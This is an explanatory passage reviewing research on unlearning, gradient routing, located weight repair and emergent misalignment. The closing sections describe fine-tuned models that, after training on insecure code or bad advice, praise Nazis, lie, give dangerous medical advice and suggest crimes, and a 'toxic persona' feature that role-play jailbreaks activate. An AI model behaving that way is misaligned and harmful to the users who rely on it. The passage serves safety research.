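Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They set aside a few attention heads and neurons in every layer and treated each text according to its label.

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous | All | Designated |
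| Safe | All except the designated ones | All except the designated ones |
| None | All | All |

After training, the developers set the designated weights to zero. By then the model has been trained to work without them, which should limit the damage. SGTM also calculates the full error signal before discarding the unwanted weight changes. The original method cut the signal off on its way back, which distorted learning in earlier layers. It also let hazardous text change some weights that the developers meant to keep.

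To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the other weights:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Under filtering, the leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage after deletion also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though all these models are tiny.

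The researchers checked for absorption directly by measuring which weights each text would change without a mask. Spanish text changed the designated weights far more strongly than English text did. For the other weights, the difference was small and seems too small to explain the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

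A more realistic test used models with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained its natural errors. In each layer, the researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

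Since losses are hard to interpret, they converted each one into computing effort. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

loss = *αC*<sup>−*β*</sup>

where *C* is the amount of computation. If a model's loss on medicine matches that of an ordinary model trained with 62% of the computation, its penalty on medicine is 38%. A high penalty is good for biology and bad for everything else.

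| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Culture, geography, history | Steps to relearn biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

The filters have negative penalties in the third column because their models spent the time saved on biology reading more about other subjects.

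SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its advantage over the weak filter is less obvious, because the weak filter removed nearly as much biology by this measure and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that a frontier model might learn a lot from the few documents that escape a filter, which would make filtering less effective than it looks here. They also compared the models throughout training and found that the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given level of other knowledge.

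In the relearning test, the researchers trained each model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps, while the SGTM model needed seven times as many. But the SGTM model was also slightly worse in general, which could slow any kind of learning, so the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, when it was no better in general than the SGTM model. The later stages of relearning looked the same for both. SGTM seems to resist relearning about as well as leaving the biology articles out, which is a good result for a model trained on them.

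The filtered models also count against premise 2, the claim that engineers can confine a repair only to a separable part. They know little biology, even though they have no separate part for it. The advantage of a separate part is that one training run produces two models, one with the knowledge and one without, so a developer could give the first to biologists and the second to the public. With full masking, however, the version meant to know biology learned it so inefficiently that its penalty was 85%. Looser masks reduced the penalty, and deleting the part still caused strong forgetting.

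The results depend heavily on the details of the method. In the same experiment, the original form of gradient routing ended up roughly where the weakly filtered model had been after a fifth of its training. All these results come from testing how well models predict Wikipedia articles, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on questions about hazardous knowledge.

### Larger models and more categories

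The main follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), describes a method called GRAM and tests it on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In one experiment, researchers trained an 800-million-weight model on web text, code and scientific papers, plus four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. A single training run approximated a set of models, each trained without some of the four subjects. GRAM matched data filtering at removing the unwanted subjects and keeping the others, and malicious fine-tuning restored the removed knowledge less easily than it did after ordinary unlearning. When only part of the data had labels, GRAM removed far more than filtering did. This result agrees with the pattern in the smaller models and extends it to subjects that developers worry about.

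Researchers have begun to route behaviour as well as knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, using models as large as the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-8B. Each model has two small sets of extra weights, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unintended behaviour in an attempt, the kept set learns nothing from that attempt and the other set learns at double strength, so the overall learning signal stays the same.

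### Changing only the separation

SGTM and RMU differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether separation itself makes removal less damaging. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Evžen Wybitul and colleagues tested this by using SGTM to make models with different degrees of entanglement between biology and other knowledge. Instead of deleting the designated weights, they then applied ordinary unlearning methods, which used no information about how the models had been trained.

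The six models had the same size and training text as the Wikipedia models above. One was trained normally throughout. Four switched to SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, and one used SGTM from the start.

To measure entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues took 1,024 passages on each of two subjects and averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each passage, so that each passage became a point and each subject a cloud of points. The more the clouds overlap, the more entangled the subjects are. One of their three measures compares the scatter within each cloud with the distance between the clouds. Another is based on how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other, calculated along many random lines because the calculation is easy on a line. If the points of one cloud fall at 1 and 2 on a line and those of the other at 4 and 6, they pair up in order with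 gaps of 3 and 4, and the average squared gap is 12.5.

On all three measures, biology moved further from other subjects as the share of SGTM training grew, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. As a control, the researchers compared medicine, chemistry and earth science with the remaining non-biology subjects, two groups that SGTM was not meant to separate. These groups also moved apart, probably because articles on medicine contain some biology, but only a quarter to a third as far.

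The three unlearning methods work differently. Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text less probable, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their old values. RMU scrambles one layer's activations on biology text and holds its activations on other text steady. The researchers compared the models once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the correct token had lost about a third of its probability.

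| Method | Damage to other knowledge, least separated model relative to most separated | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | Clear division between the three less separated and three more separated models |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | Same direction, but the error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20% SGTM did as well as the more separated ones |

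Medicine, chemistry and earth science were harder to protect because none of the methods trained on them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to them in the least separated model. The models fell in the same order under weight divergence regularisation, though their ranges overlapped, and in no clear order under RMU.

### Why this is causal evidence

Earlier studies of entanglement had kept the model fixed and changed either the data or the unlearning method. If unlearning biology damages a model's knowledge of medicine more than its knowledge of history, entanglement could be the reason, but knowledge of medicine might be easier to damage for some other reason. Wybitul and colleagues instead set the degree of separation themselves and kept the data and methods the same. They also measured each model's losses against its own starting point. Differences in damage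 must therefore come from something SGTM changed in the model.

That something need not be entanglement alone, as the researchers acknowledge. SGTM also gathers biology into a few known weights, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from that and how much from less overlap in the model's activity. This hardly matters for the argument about repair, because both are ways for a part to be separable. The experiment gives good support to a graded version of premise 2, on which removing knowledge does less damage to the rest of what the model knows when that knowledge is more separable. It doesn't support the "only if", because the ordinary model forgot biology too, and with RMU the damage to its other knowledge was very small.

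Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, found that engineers can also reduce entanglement after training. Their method summarises each text as a vector of length 1 and adds a term to the unlearning objective. Given vectors *a* for an unwanted text, *p* for a paraphrase of it and *n* for a wanted text, a training step would move *a* by a small multiple of *p* − *n*. If *a* is (0.8, 0.6), *p* is (1, 0) and *n* is (0, 1), a step of 0.1 moves *a* to (0.9, 0.5) and reduces its overlap with the wanted text from 0.6 to 0.5.

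Adding this term improved the overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark that they tried, on models with up to 8 billion weights. It cut entanglement by up to 88%. In a further test, they first separated the two kinds of text without trying to make the model forget anything. An unmodified unlearning method then worked better, and the forgotten knowledge was harder to recover. This resembles the Wikipedia result, but in much larger models.

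### Choosing the category and its boundary

Developers who use routing must decide what counts as hazardous before they train the model. If they later discover a new danger, the designated weights won't contain it, and they must either train again or fall back on unlearning. Tang and Khanna's method may help in that case. Developers also have to choose which text to route, how many weights to set aside and how strongly to mask the rest, and Cloud and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to all of these choices.

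Absorption makes up for missing labels, but someone still has to decide where a category should end. Much of what a person needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Removing a narrow category leaves most of that in the model, while removing a broad one takes out knowledge that doctors need. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm another that depends on it, and claim only that routing should give a better trade-off. There is a sign of this in the Wikipedia results, where even the weak filter, which dropped no medical articles, made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, presumably because biology helps in learning them. No arrangement of the weights can remove this dependence, because it comes from the subjects themselves.

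In cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender may need the same fact. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for such cases that changes only the last quarter of a model's layers. The rationale is that earlier layers process vocabulary and syntax, which harmless and hazardous requests share, while later layers process the whole sentence and can distinguish the two. The method aims to change how a model responds to a hazardous request, and it leaves the knowledge almost untouched. On three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, it changed scores on WMDP's multiple-choice questions by at most 2.1 percentage points.

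Even a clean deletion offers limited protection against someone who already has the missing information. An attacker can paste a technical document into the prompt and ask the model to work from it. Filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to be vulnerable too.

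## Repairing wrong answers in mathematics and code

A mistake in mathematics is harder to trace than a wrong birthplace. The model's solution may run to thousands of tokens, and a slip at any step can make everything after it wrong. Similarly, one outdated argument in code can make a whole program fail. But these answers are easy to check, by comparing the final number with the correct one or running the program's tests. Researchers can therefore measure precisely how well a repair works, and can also use the results as a training signal.

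### One damaged matrix

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) created the most local failure of this kind in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They copied Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights and 64 layers, and overwrote part of the copy with random noise. The noise replaced eight rows of the output matrix of the feed-forward module in layer 30, the kind of matrix that ROME edits to change a fact. Together, these rows hold 139,264 weights and determine eight of the numbers that the module adds to the residual stream. The noise was 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread; noise of 20 or 60 times the spread had not broken the model.

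The undamaged model then had to repair the copy. It could inspect and change the copy's weights with short programs and test the copy up to 20 times, but could not retrain it. The researchers told it only that some values were corrupted. Activity in the copy grew sharply with depth, so the model first edited the earliest layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in every other matrix. The model named the right matrix and capped its weights at 15 times the median. It also applied this cap to 19 undamaged matrices in layers 0 to 10.

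Fan and colleagues tested each part of this repair separately on 200 new mathematics problems.

| Version of the model | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| All 20 matrices capped | 33.0% |
| Only the named matrix capped | 55.0% |
| Only the other 19 capped | 0.5% |

Here the fix clearly depended on the location, because the same rule applied in 19 wrong places solved only one of 200 problems. The unnecessary edits also lowered the repaired copy's score by 22 percentage points compared with capping the named matrix alone.

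The repair greatly reduced the noise in the eight rows but did not restore their original weights, since the capped values were uncorrelated with the old ones. The copy recovered because the remaining noise was too weak to overwhelm everything else, and the copy could evidently work without whatever those rows used to contribute. The full repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image questions from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics. One would expect this if the repair removed the fault itself and not just its effect on one task.

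Even a fault as local as this one can be hard to find. Models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights all failed to repair damaged copies of themselves. The 9-billion-weight model wrote code that printed the spread of each matrix, and the damaged matrix had a spread about eight times as large as any other, but the model did not act on this.

Fan and colleagues planted the damage because a failed repair of a natural fault is hard to interpret. The editor may be inadequate, or the fault may have no cause in the weights that an edit could remove. Natural faults are also unlikely to be revealed by a weight 1,397 times the median.

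Their own attempt to repair a natural fault turned out quite differently. The undamaged model often ran out of tokens before finishing a solution. In one session, a direction in layer 8 distinguished finished from unfinished answers, and weakening it by 5% raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. A change spread across the whole model worked better. In a later session, under a slightly different procedure, accuracy rose to 63.8% after one kind of bias (a constant added in the calculation) was raised by the same amount in every layer that used a form of attention that needs less computation.

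### Searching for the units behind ordinary mistakes

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for local causes of mistakes that nobody had planted. They collected word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, that Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B got wrong. Another model then corrected each solution with as few changes as possible. In one problem, a shopper gets 20% off a $200 leaf blower, and the model subtracts $20 instead of $40. The correction changes only that step and the total.

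Liu and colleagues search over single rows of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward module. Two of these matrices set the neurons' activity, and the third turns that activity into the module's output. The researchers count a row as part of the "error circuit" if switching it off helps fix the mistakes without spoiling correct answers.

With far too many rows to test one by one, they train a mask. Every row *u* gets an adjustable number *z<sub>u</sub>*, which starts at *z*<sub>0</sub>, and the degree to which the row is closed is

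*c<sub>u</sub>* = 2*σ*((*z*<sub>0</sub> − *z<sub>u</sub>*)/*τ*) − 1

with negative results set to 0. Here *σ* is the same function as in SimNPO, and *τ* is a setting. At the start *c<sub>u</sub>* is 0, so every row is open. If *z<sub>u</sub>* drops to 1.1*τ* below its starting value, *σ* is 0.75 and the row is half closed. The model itself always runs with each row fully on or fully off, depending on a threshold and on a limit to how many rows each matrix may lose. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the mask, so that the corrected solutions become more probable and the solutions that were already right stay probable.

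This first mask has a weakness. It is trained on finished, corrected solutions, but a model working alone continues from its own text, which may already contain a slip. Liu and colleagues therefore refine the mask with reinforcement learning. The masked model writes four solutions to each problem, and each solution earns a reward *r* for its final answer and its reasoning. The reward is then compared with the rest of the group:

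*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation

If two solutions score 1 and two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good solutions get *A* = 1 and the bad ones *A* = −1. Training changes the mask to make the good solutions more likely and the bad ones less likely. Afterwards, the researchers switch rows back on in groups wherever this does no harm. About 1.4% of the rows stayed off in Llama and 1.5% in Qwen.

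In the last step they switch these rows back on and fine-tune them on the corrected solutions, with the rest of the model frozen. For comparison, they also fine-tune each model on the same problems using LoRA adapters and no mask.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected mistakes: before repair | 6.0% | 0% |
| Collected mistakes: rows switched off | 69.0% | 50.5% |
| Collected mistakes: rows tuned | 75.5% | 53.5% |
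| GSM8K: before repair | 73% | 80% |
| GSM8K: rows tuned | 77% | 91% |
| GSM8K: ordinary fine-tuning | 50% | 88% |
| Eight other tests: before repair | 62.4% | 66.6% |
| Eight other tests: rows tuned | 61.3% | 66.6% |
| Eight other tests: ordinary fine-tuning | 56.6% | 66.8% |

The GSM8K scores are a better guide than the rise from 6.0% to 75.5%, because three quarters of the collected mistakes were also training examples, while the GSM8K problems were not used in the repair. A model can apparently learn a set of corrections without getting better at the subject. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to medical questions, Llama's accuracy on the collected mistakes rose from 0% to 81%, but its score on the public medical test stayed at 59%.

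### Rewording the problems

To see whether the mask had captured a faulty way of reasoning, Liu and colleagues also studied narrower failures. For each model, they made five sets of 100 problems. The problems in each set used the same line of reasoning but different names and numbers. Switching off between 0.26% and 0.74% of the rows raised accuracy on every set, from between 0% and 36% to between 76% and 95%.

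They then reworded the problems and applied the old masks unchanged. The masks still raised accuracy by 46 points on average in Llama, but by only 15 in Qwen. On problems with a misleading premise, for instance, Qwen's mask had raised accuracy from 2% to 93% with the original wording, but raised it only from 28% to 42% with the new wording. A fresh search on the reworded problems found another small set of rows, and switching those off brought accuracy to 95%.

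If the first mask had isolated a faulty step of reasoning, the wording of the problem should have mattered much less. In Qwen, the mask seems to have picked out rows tied largely to one phrasing of the problem. Llama's masks fit the description of components with their own function fairly well, but Qwen's fit it rather badly.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as a rival

Liu and colleagues checked whether any equally small set of rows would work, and found that random sets did far worse. For two of the narrow failures in each model, they started from ten random masks of the same size and put them through the same optimisation. Switching off the resulting rows gave average accuracies between 0% and 13.5%, with no single result above 30%, compared with 90% to 95% for the rows their method had identified.

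But they never fine-tuned the random rows, although the final repair uses fine-tuning. Switching a row off can only remove what it contributes, whereas training can make it contribute something new. Fine-tuned random rows might therefore do just as well, as random neurons did in the unlearning experiments of Lee and colleagues.

The most informative comparison available is therefore with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no location step. On Qwen, the located repair scored 91% on GSM8K and fine-tuning scored 88%. All these results come from a single random seed, so some of that lead may be luck. A located repair that used only the first, unrefined mask scored 87%, slightly worse than fine-tuning.

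The small lead counts against premise 2. Qwen gained 11 points from the located repair, but 8 of those were available without locating anything, and the eight other tests showed no overall loss. Finding the right rows may have improved the repair a little, but a repair was possible without it.

The Llama results look more favourable to the claim. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's GSM8K score by 23 points and cut its accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic from 73% to 38%, while the located repair left that accuracy at 68%. Premise 2 predicts this collateral damage. But I would be cautious about this result, because a training run that makes a model much worse at the task it trains on may have had unsuitable settings.

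As with OracleGrad, some of the benefit may also come from changing so few weights. Fine-tuning a random 1.4% of the rows would show how much depends on which rows are changed.

Reinforcement learning needs even less guidance about where to act. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained models by adjusting only a handful of numbers *v<sub>i</sub>*, whose effect they spread over the model's weight matrices:

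*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub> + …)*V*<sup>T</sup>

The matrices *U*, Σ and *V* describe the strongest directions of the existing matrix *W*, and each *P<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed random matrix. Many weight matrices share the same trained numbers *v<sub>i</sub>*, so nobody has to choose where to make the change. Training 13 of these numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83%.

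These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because Morris and colleagues trained on all 7,500 GSM8K training problems, not on a collection of corrected mistakes. They also tested only mathematics, so the results don't show what else changed. Still, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is hardly enough to store new mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn on abilities the model already had.

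In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made four comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models newly solved between 11 and 68 of 300 problems, but the original models had already solved each of these at least once in 200 attempts. Such mistakes may not come from a faulty part, since the model can already produce the right answer but does so too rarely.

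A repair can also strengthen the components that favour the right answer. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) first find the pivotal token in a wrong solution, which is the first one that turns the final answer from right to wrong. To do this, they give the model longer and longer pieces of the solution and let it finish each one. In one problem about absent pupils, the solution reaches "6 girls were absent, but", and the model gets the right answer if the next word is "the" and a wrong one if it is "no". The researchers then train a mask to find attention heads and neurons that favour the right word when their output is doubled, and they fine-tune only those.

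Changing as little as 1.59% of these components raised accuracy by up to 11.4 points on variants of GSM8K problems, with little effect on general tests. The changed components had been contributing to the right answer, but too weakly, and had not caused the mistakes.

### Code written for an old library

Code models make errors when programming libraries change, because they keep writing for the versions they saw in training. For example, a release may remove the argument *loop* from the function *wait_for*, and a model trained on the old version will go on supplying it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, tried to repair such errors in three code models, using 622 tasks in Python and 708 in Rust. For each task, they gave the repair method a description of the new interface and one correct solution, then tested the repaired model on the task without the description.

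Their method, ASTRA, begins by finding the tokens in the correct solution at which the model prefers something else, or prefers the right token only narrowly. After the last valid argument of *wait_for*, the model should close the bracket but prefers a comma. For each such token *t*, the method calculates a vector *c<sub>t</sub>* from the weights that score the two candidates. Adding a vector *v* to the final residual stream raises the right token's lead by *c<sub>t</sub>* · *v* / *s<sub>t</sub>*, where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the factor by which the model rescales the stream. Each neuron *j* then gets the score

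score<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> |*k<sub>j,t</sub>* (*c<sub>t</sub>* · *w<sub>j</sub>*) / *s<sub>t</sub>*|

where *k<sub>j,t</sub>* is the neuron's activity and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the direction along which it writes to the stream. A neuron with activity 4 and *c<sub>t</sub>* · *w<sub>j</sub>* = −0.5 adds 1 to its score if *s<sub>t</sub>* is 2. The minus sign means that it favours the wrong token, but the formula ignores this, because a patch can turn such a neuron around.

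The patch changes the directions *w<sub>j</sub>* of the highest-scoring neurons so that every right token leads by at least 5 units. Suppose a wrong token is ahead by 1, so the right one has to gain 6. Two neurons have activities of 2 and 1 at that point, *s<sub>t</sub>* is 1, and *d* is a direction with *c<sub>t</sub>* · *d* = 1. Adding 2.4*d* to the first neuron and 1.2*d* to the second produces a gain of 2 × 2.4 + 1 × 1.2 = 6. No smaller total change would be enough, and the more active neuron gets the larger change.

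A real task has many failing tokens, between 85 and 293 on average, and correcting one disturbs the others. ASTRA therefore solves for all of them at once:

change in *w<sub>j</sub>* = *D<sub>j</sub>* Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *λ<sub>u</sub>k<sub>j,u</sub>d<sub>u</sub>*, with *Aλ* = *γ*

The list *γ* contains the gain that each token needs, and the table *A* shows how much a correction for one token moves each of the others. *D<sub>j</sub>* is small for neurons that are often active on unrelated text, which protects other behaviour. Solving linear equations gives the strengths *λ* without any training. In the example above, *D<sub>j</sub>* is 1 and *λ* is 1.2. The equations do not include the effect of a patch on later layers, so the method measures the model again after each patch and repeats the calculation up to ten times. Correcting the tokens one after another instead lowered the success rate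 by 34 points.

### Blamed neurons and useful neurons

Gu and colleagues also asked whether the neurons blamed for a failure are the best ones to change. They calculated a patch that could use every neuron in a layer, then compared the list of neurons it relied on most with an equally long list of the highest-scoring neurons. The overlap, meaning the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged only 0.15 to 0.20 across models and languages. For two lists of 100 neurons, that is 26 to 33 in common. Two unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.02.

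The score depends partly on a neuron's existing direction. A patch gives the neuron a new direction, so the old one hardly matters, and the neuron's activity on the failing tokens matters instead. Qian and colleagues drew the same distinction between where a model stores information and where an update works best, and here it is measured for each neuron.

The low overlap is weaker evidence against located repair than it seems, because the second list comes from the researchers' own equations and is not an independent record of the best neurons. ASTRA also chooses its neurons by the blame score, and its repairs still work because patching many different sets of neurons can produce an adequate repair. When Gu and colleagues changed the score but kept the patching method the same, results differed by more than 20 points in OpenCoder-8B and did not differ significantly in OxCoder-9B. They did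 not include randomly chosen neurons in this comparison.

The table gives the share of tasks for which the repaired model's program passed all tests. STAR is an earlier method that also picks out the units behind a failure and updates only those.

| Model and language | Unrepaired | Ordinary fine-tuning | STAR | ASTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4% | 7.7% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
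| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2% | 11.6% | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4% | 23.5% | 39.7% | 61.9% |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1% | 52.4% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3% | 45.2% | 44.1% | 47.3% |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 82.8% |
| Average | 20.1% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 66.7% |

Located repair does much better in code than it did in mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped the smallest model, though it came close to ASTRA on Python in OxCoder-9B. Fine-tuning was a fairly weak baseline, with ten training steps and default settings, whereas Gu and colleagues had tuned ASTRA's settings on part of the same benchmarks. Leaving that part out hardly changed ASTRA's average.

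The test is also narrow. The researchers repaired a fresh copy of the model for every task and then posed the same task in different words. A pass shows that the model can now write that program without being told about the new interface, but not that it would use the interface correctly in other programs. The results also don't show how many patches one model can hold, which was the main difficulty with editing facts. A single patch had small side effects on unrelated code in the two larger models. The side effects were bigger in the smallest model, possibly because the patch changed a larger share of its neurons.

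### One failure in three models

The examples so far differ in both the failure and the method. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) held the failure constant and compared three models of similar size. They changed either the characters' names or the number format in GSM8K problems, for example writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". In many of the 677 pairs, a model solved the original problem and failed on the altered one.

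The researchers used activation patching on 60 such failures in each model. They ran the altered problem and, one layer at a time, replaced the activity at the changed tokens with the activity from the original problem. In a separate test, they set the output of a single attention or feed-forward module to zero. They counted a failure as recovered if the intervention restored the right answer in at least one layer.

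| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs on which the model failed | 33.5% | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Recovered by patching | 71.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Recovered by zeroing one feed-forward module | 77% | 35% | 48% |
| Recovered by the best actual repair | 12.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues call the failures localised in Llama, distributed in Mistral and entangled in Qwen. The patching results do differ enormously, but the third row complicates these labels. Zeroing a single feed-forward module restored the right answer in nearly half of Qwen's failures, even though patching never did. Some of these recoveries may be luck, since there were 28 chances per problem and zeroing a module is a crude intervention. Patching's complete failure in Qwen is also odd, because replacing the changed tokens' activity in the earliest layers should come close to giving the model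 the original problem, which it could solve. The two versions may not have lined up token by token, as "$5" and "5 dollars" need not split into the same number of tokens.

The last row matters most to an engineer. Even in Llama, where patching recovered 43 of 60 failures, the best repair fixed only 27 of 222. Patching uses activity from a run in which the model solved the same problem, whereas a repair has to work on new problems without that help. Han and colleagues tried two kinds of repair, adding a fixed correction to the model's activity and fine-tuning a few layers that the diagnosis had picked out. The two did about equally well in each model. They also tried ROME on Qwen, which then solved slightly fewer problems than before.

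The order of the repair rates only loosely matches the labels. Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, as predicted, but the gap between 12.2% and 7.2% is far smaller than the gap in patching. Three models are also too few to establish a rule.

Li and colleagues studied a failure that was much easier to locate, in which a model ranked the correct option first when it compared the options of a multiple-choice question but wrote a wrong answer when asked directly. In six cases, with models from 0.5 to 31 billion weights, silencing one feed-forward module repaired between 67.6% and 92.0% of these failures and broke at most 12% of a separate set of correct answers. Silencing the attention in the same layer repaired far fewer. The repair was confined to a known location, though the failure appeared in only 27 of 284 combinations of model and task.

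Pruning, which deletes a model's smallest weights, could also produce the failure. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the feed-forward module of layer 20 repaired 96.6% of the resulting failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, no single layer stood out, and silencing modules several layers apart had similar effects. Similar damage produced a local failure in one model and a diffuse one in the other, so engineers have to test each failure in each model to find out whether there is a single place to repair.

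## Misbehaviour that spreads after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole. The user hadn't asked for the hole, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want.

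They also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other had the same insecure answers, but the users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models misbehave on unrelated questions, so insecure code doesn't cause the spread by itself. The spread also seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant who wrote it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

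Insecure code is only one of many triggers. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The rate of misaligned answers varies with the model, the data and the questions. In related work by Turner and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

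Misbehaviour also spread when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which can't convey much about how to be malicious, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to act maliciously. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

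### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list, in this case 2.1 million. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept. Researchers disagree about whether features are a model's real parts, but Wang and colleagues used them as candidates in a four-step search.

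1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and record the average activity of every feature in each.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each one, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activity of the model's middle layer. Keep the features that make the original model misaligned when added and make the fine-tuned models better behaved when subtracted.
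4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

Step 3 is needed because a feature can become more active without causing any misbehaviour. For instance, a feature for programming might become more active after training on code and have nothing to do with malice.

The researchers focused on the ten features with the strongest effect. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

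This suggests an explanation for the spread. A model first learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, from its training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code can succeed by making the model more like a character who would write such code. That character would also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as Nazis and banks. When the user asks for vulnerable code to teach a class, an ordinary helpful assistant would supply it, so the training is less likely to make the model resemble a worse character.

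In the OpenAI study, the rise in the toxic persona's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, across all the kinds of training data examined. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rates. They also found that fine-tuning weakens features tied to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so the increase in toxic persona activity is only part of what changes.

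No single feature accounts for all the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues located the failure in a small group of features, and different training data raised different mixtures of them. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering it with a satire feature made it less accurate. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from steering with any single feature.

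### A single direction in the residual stream

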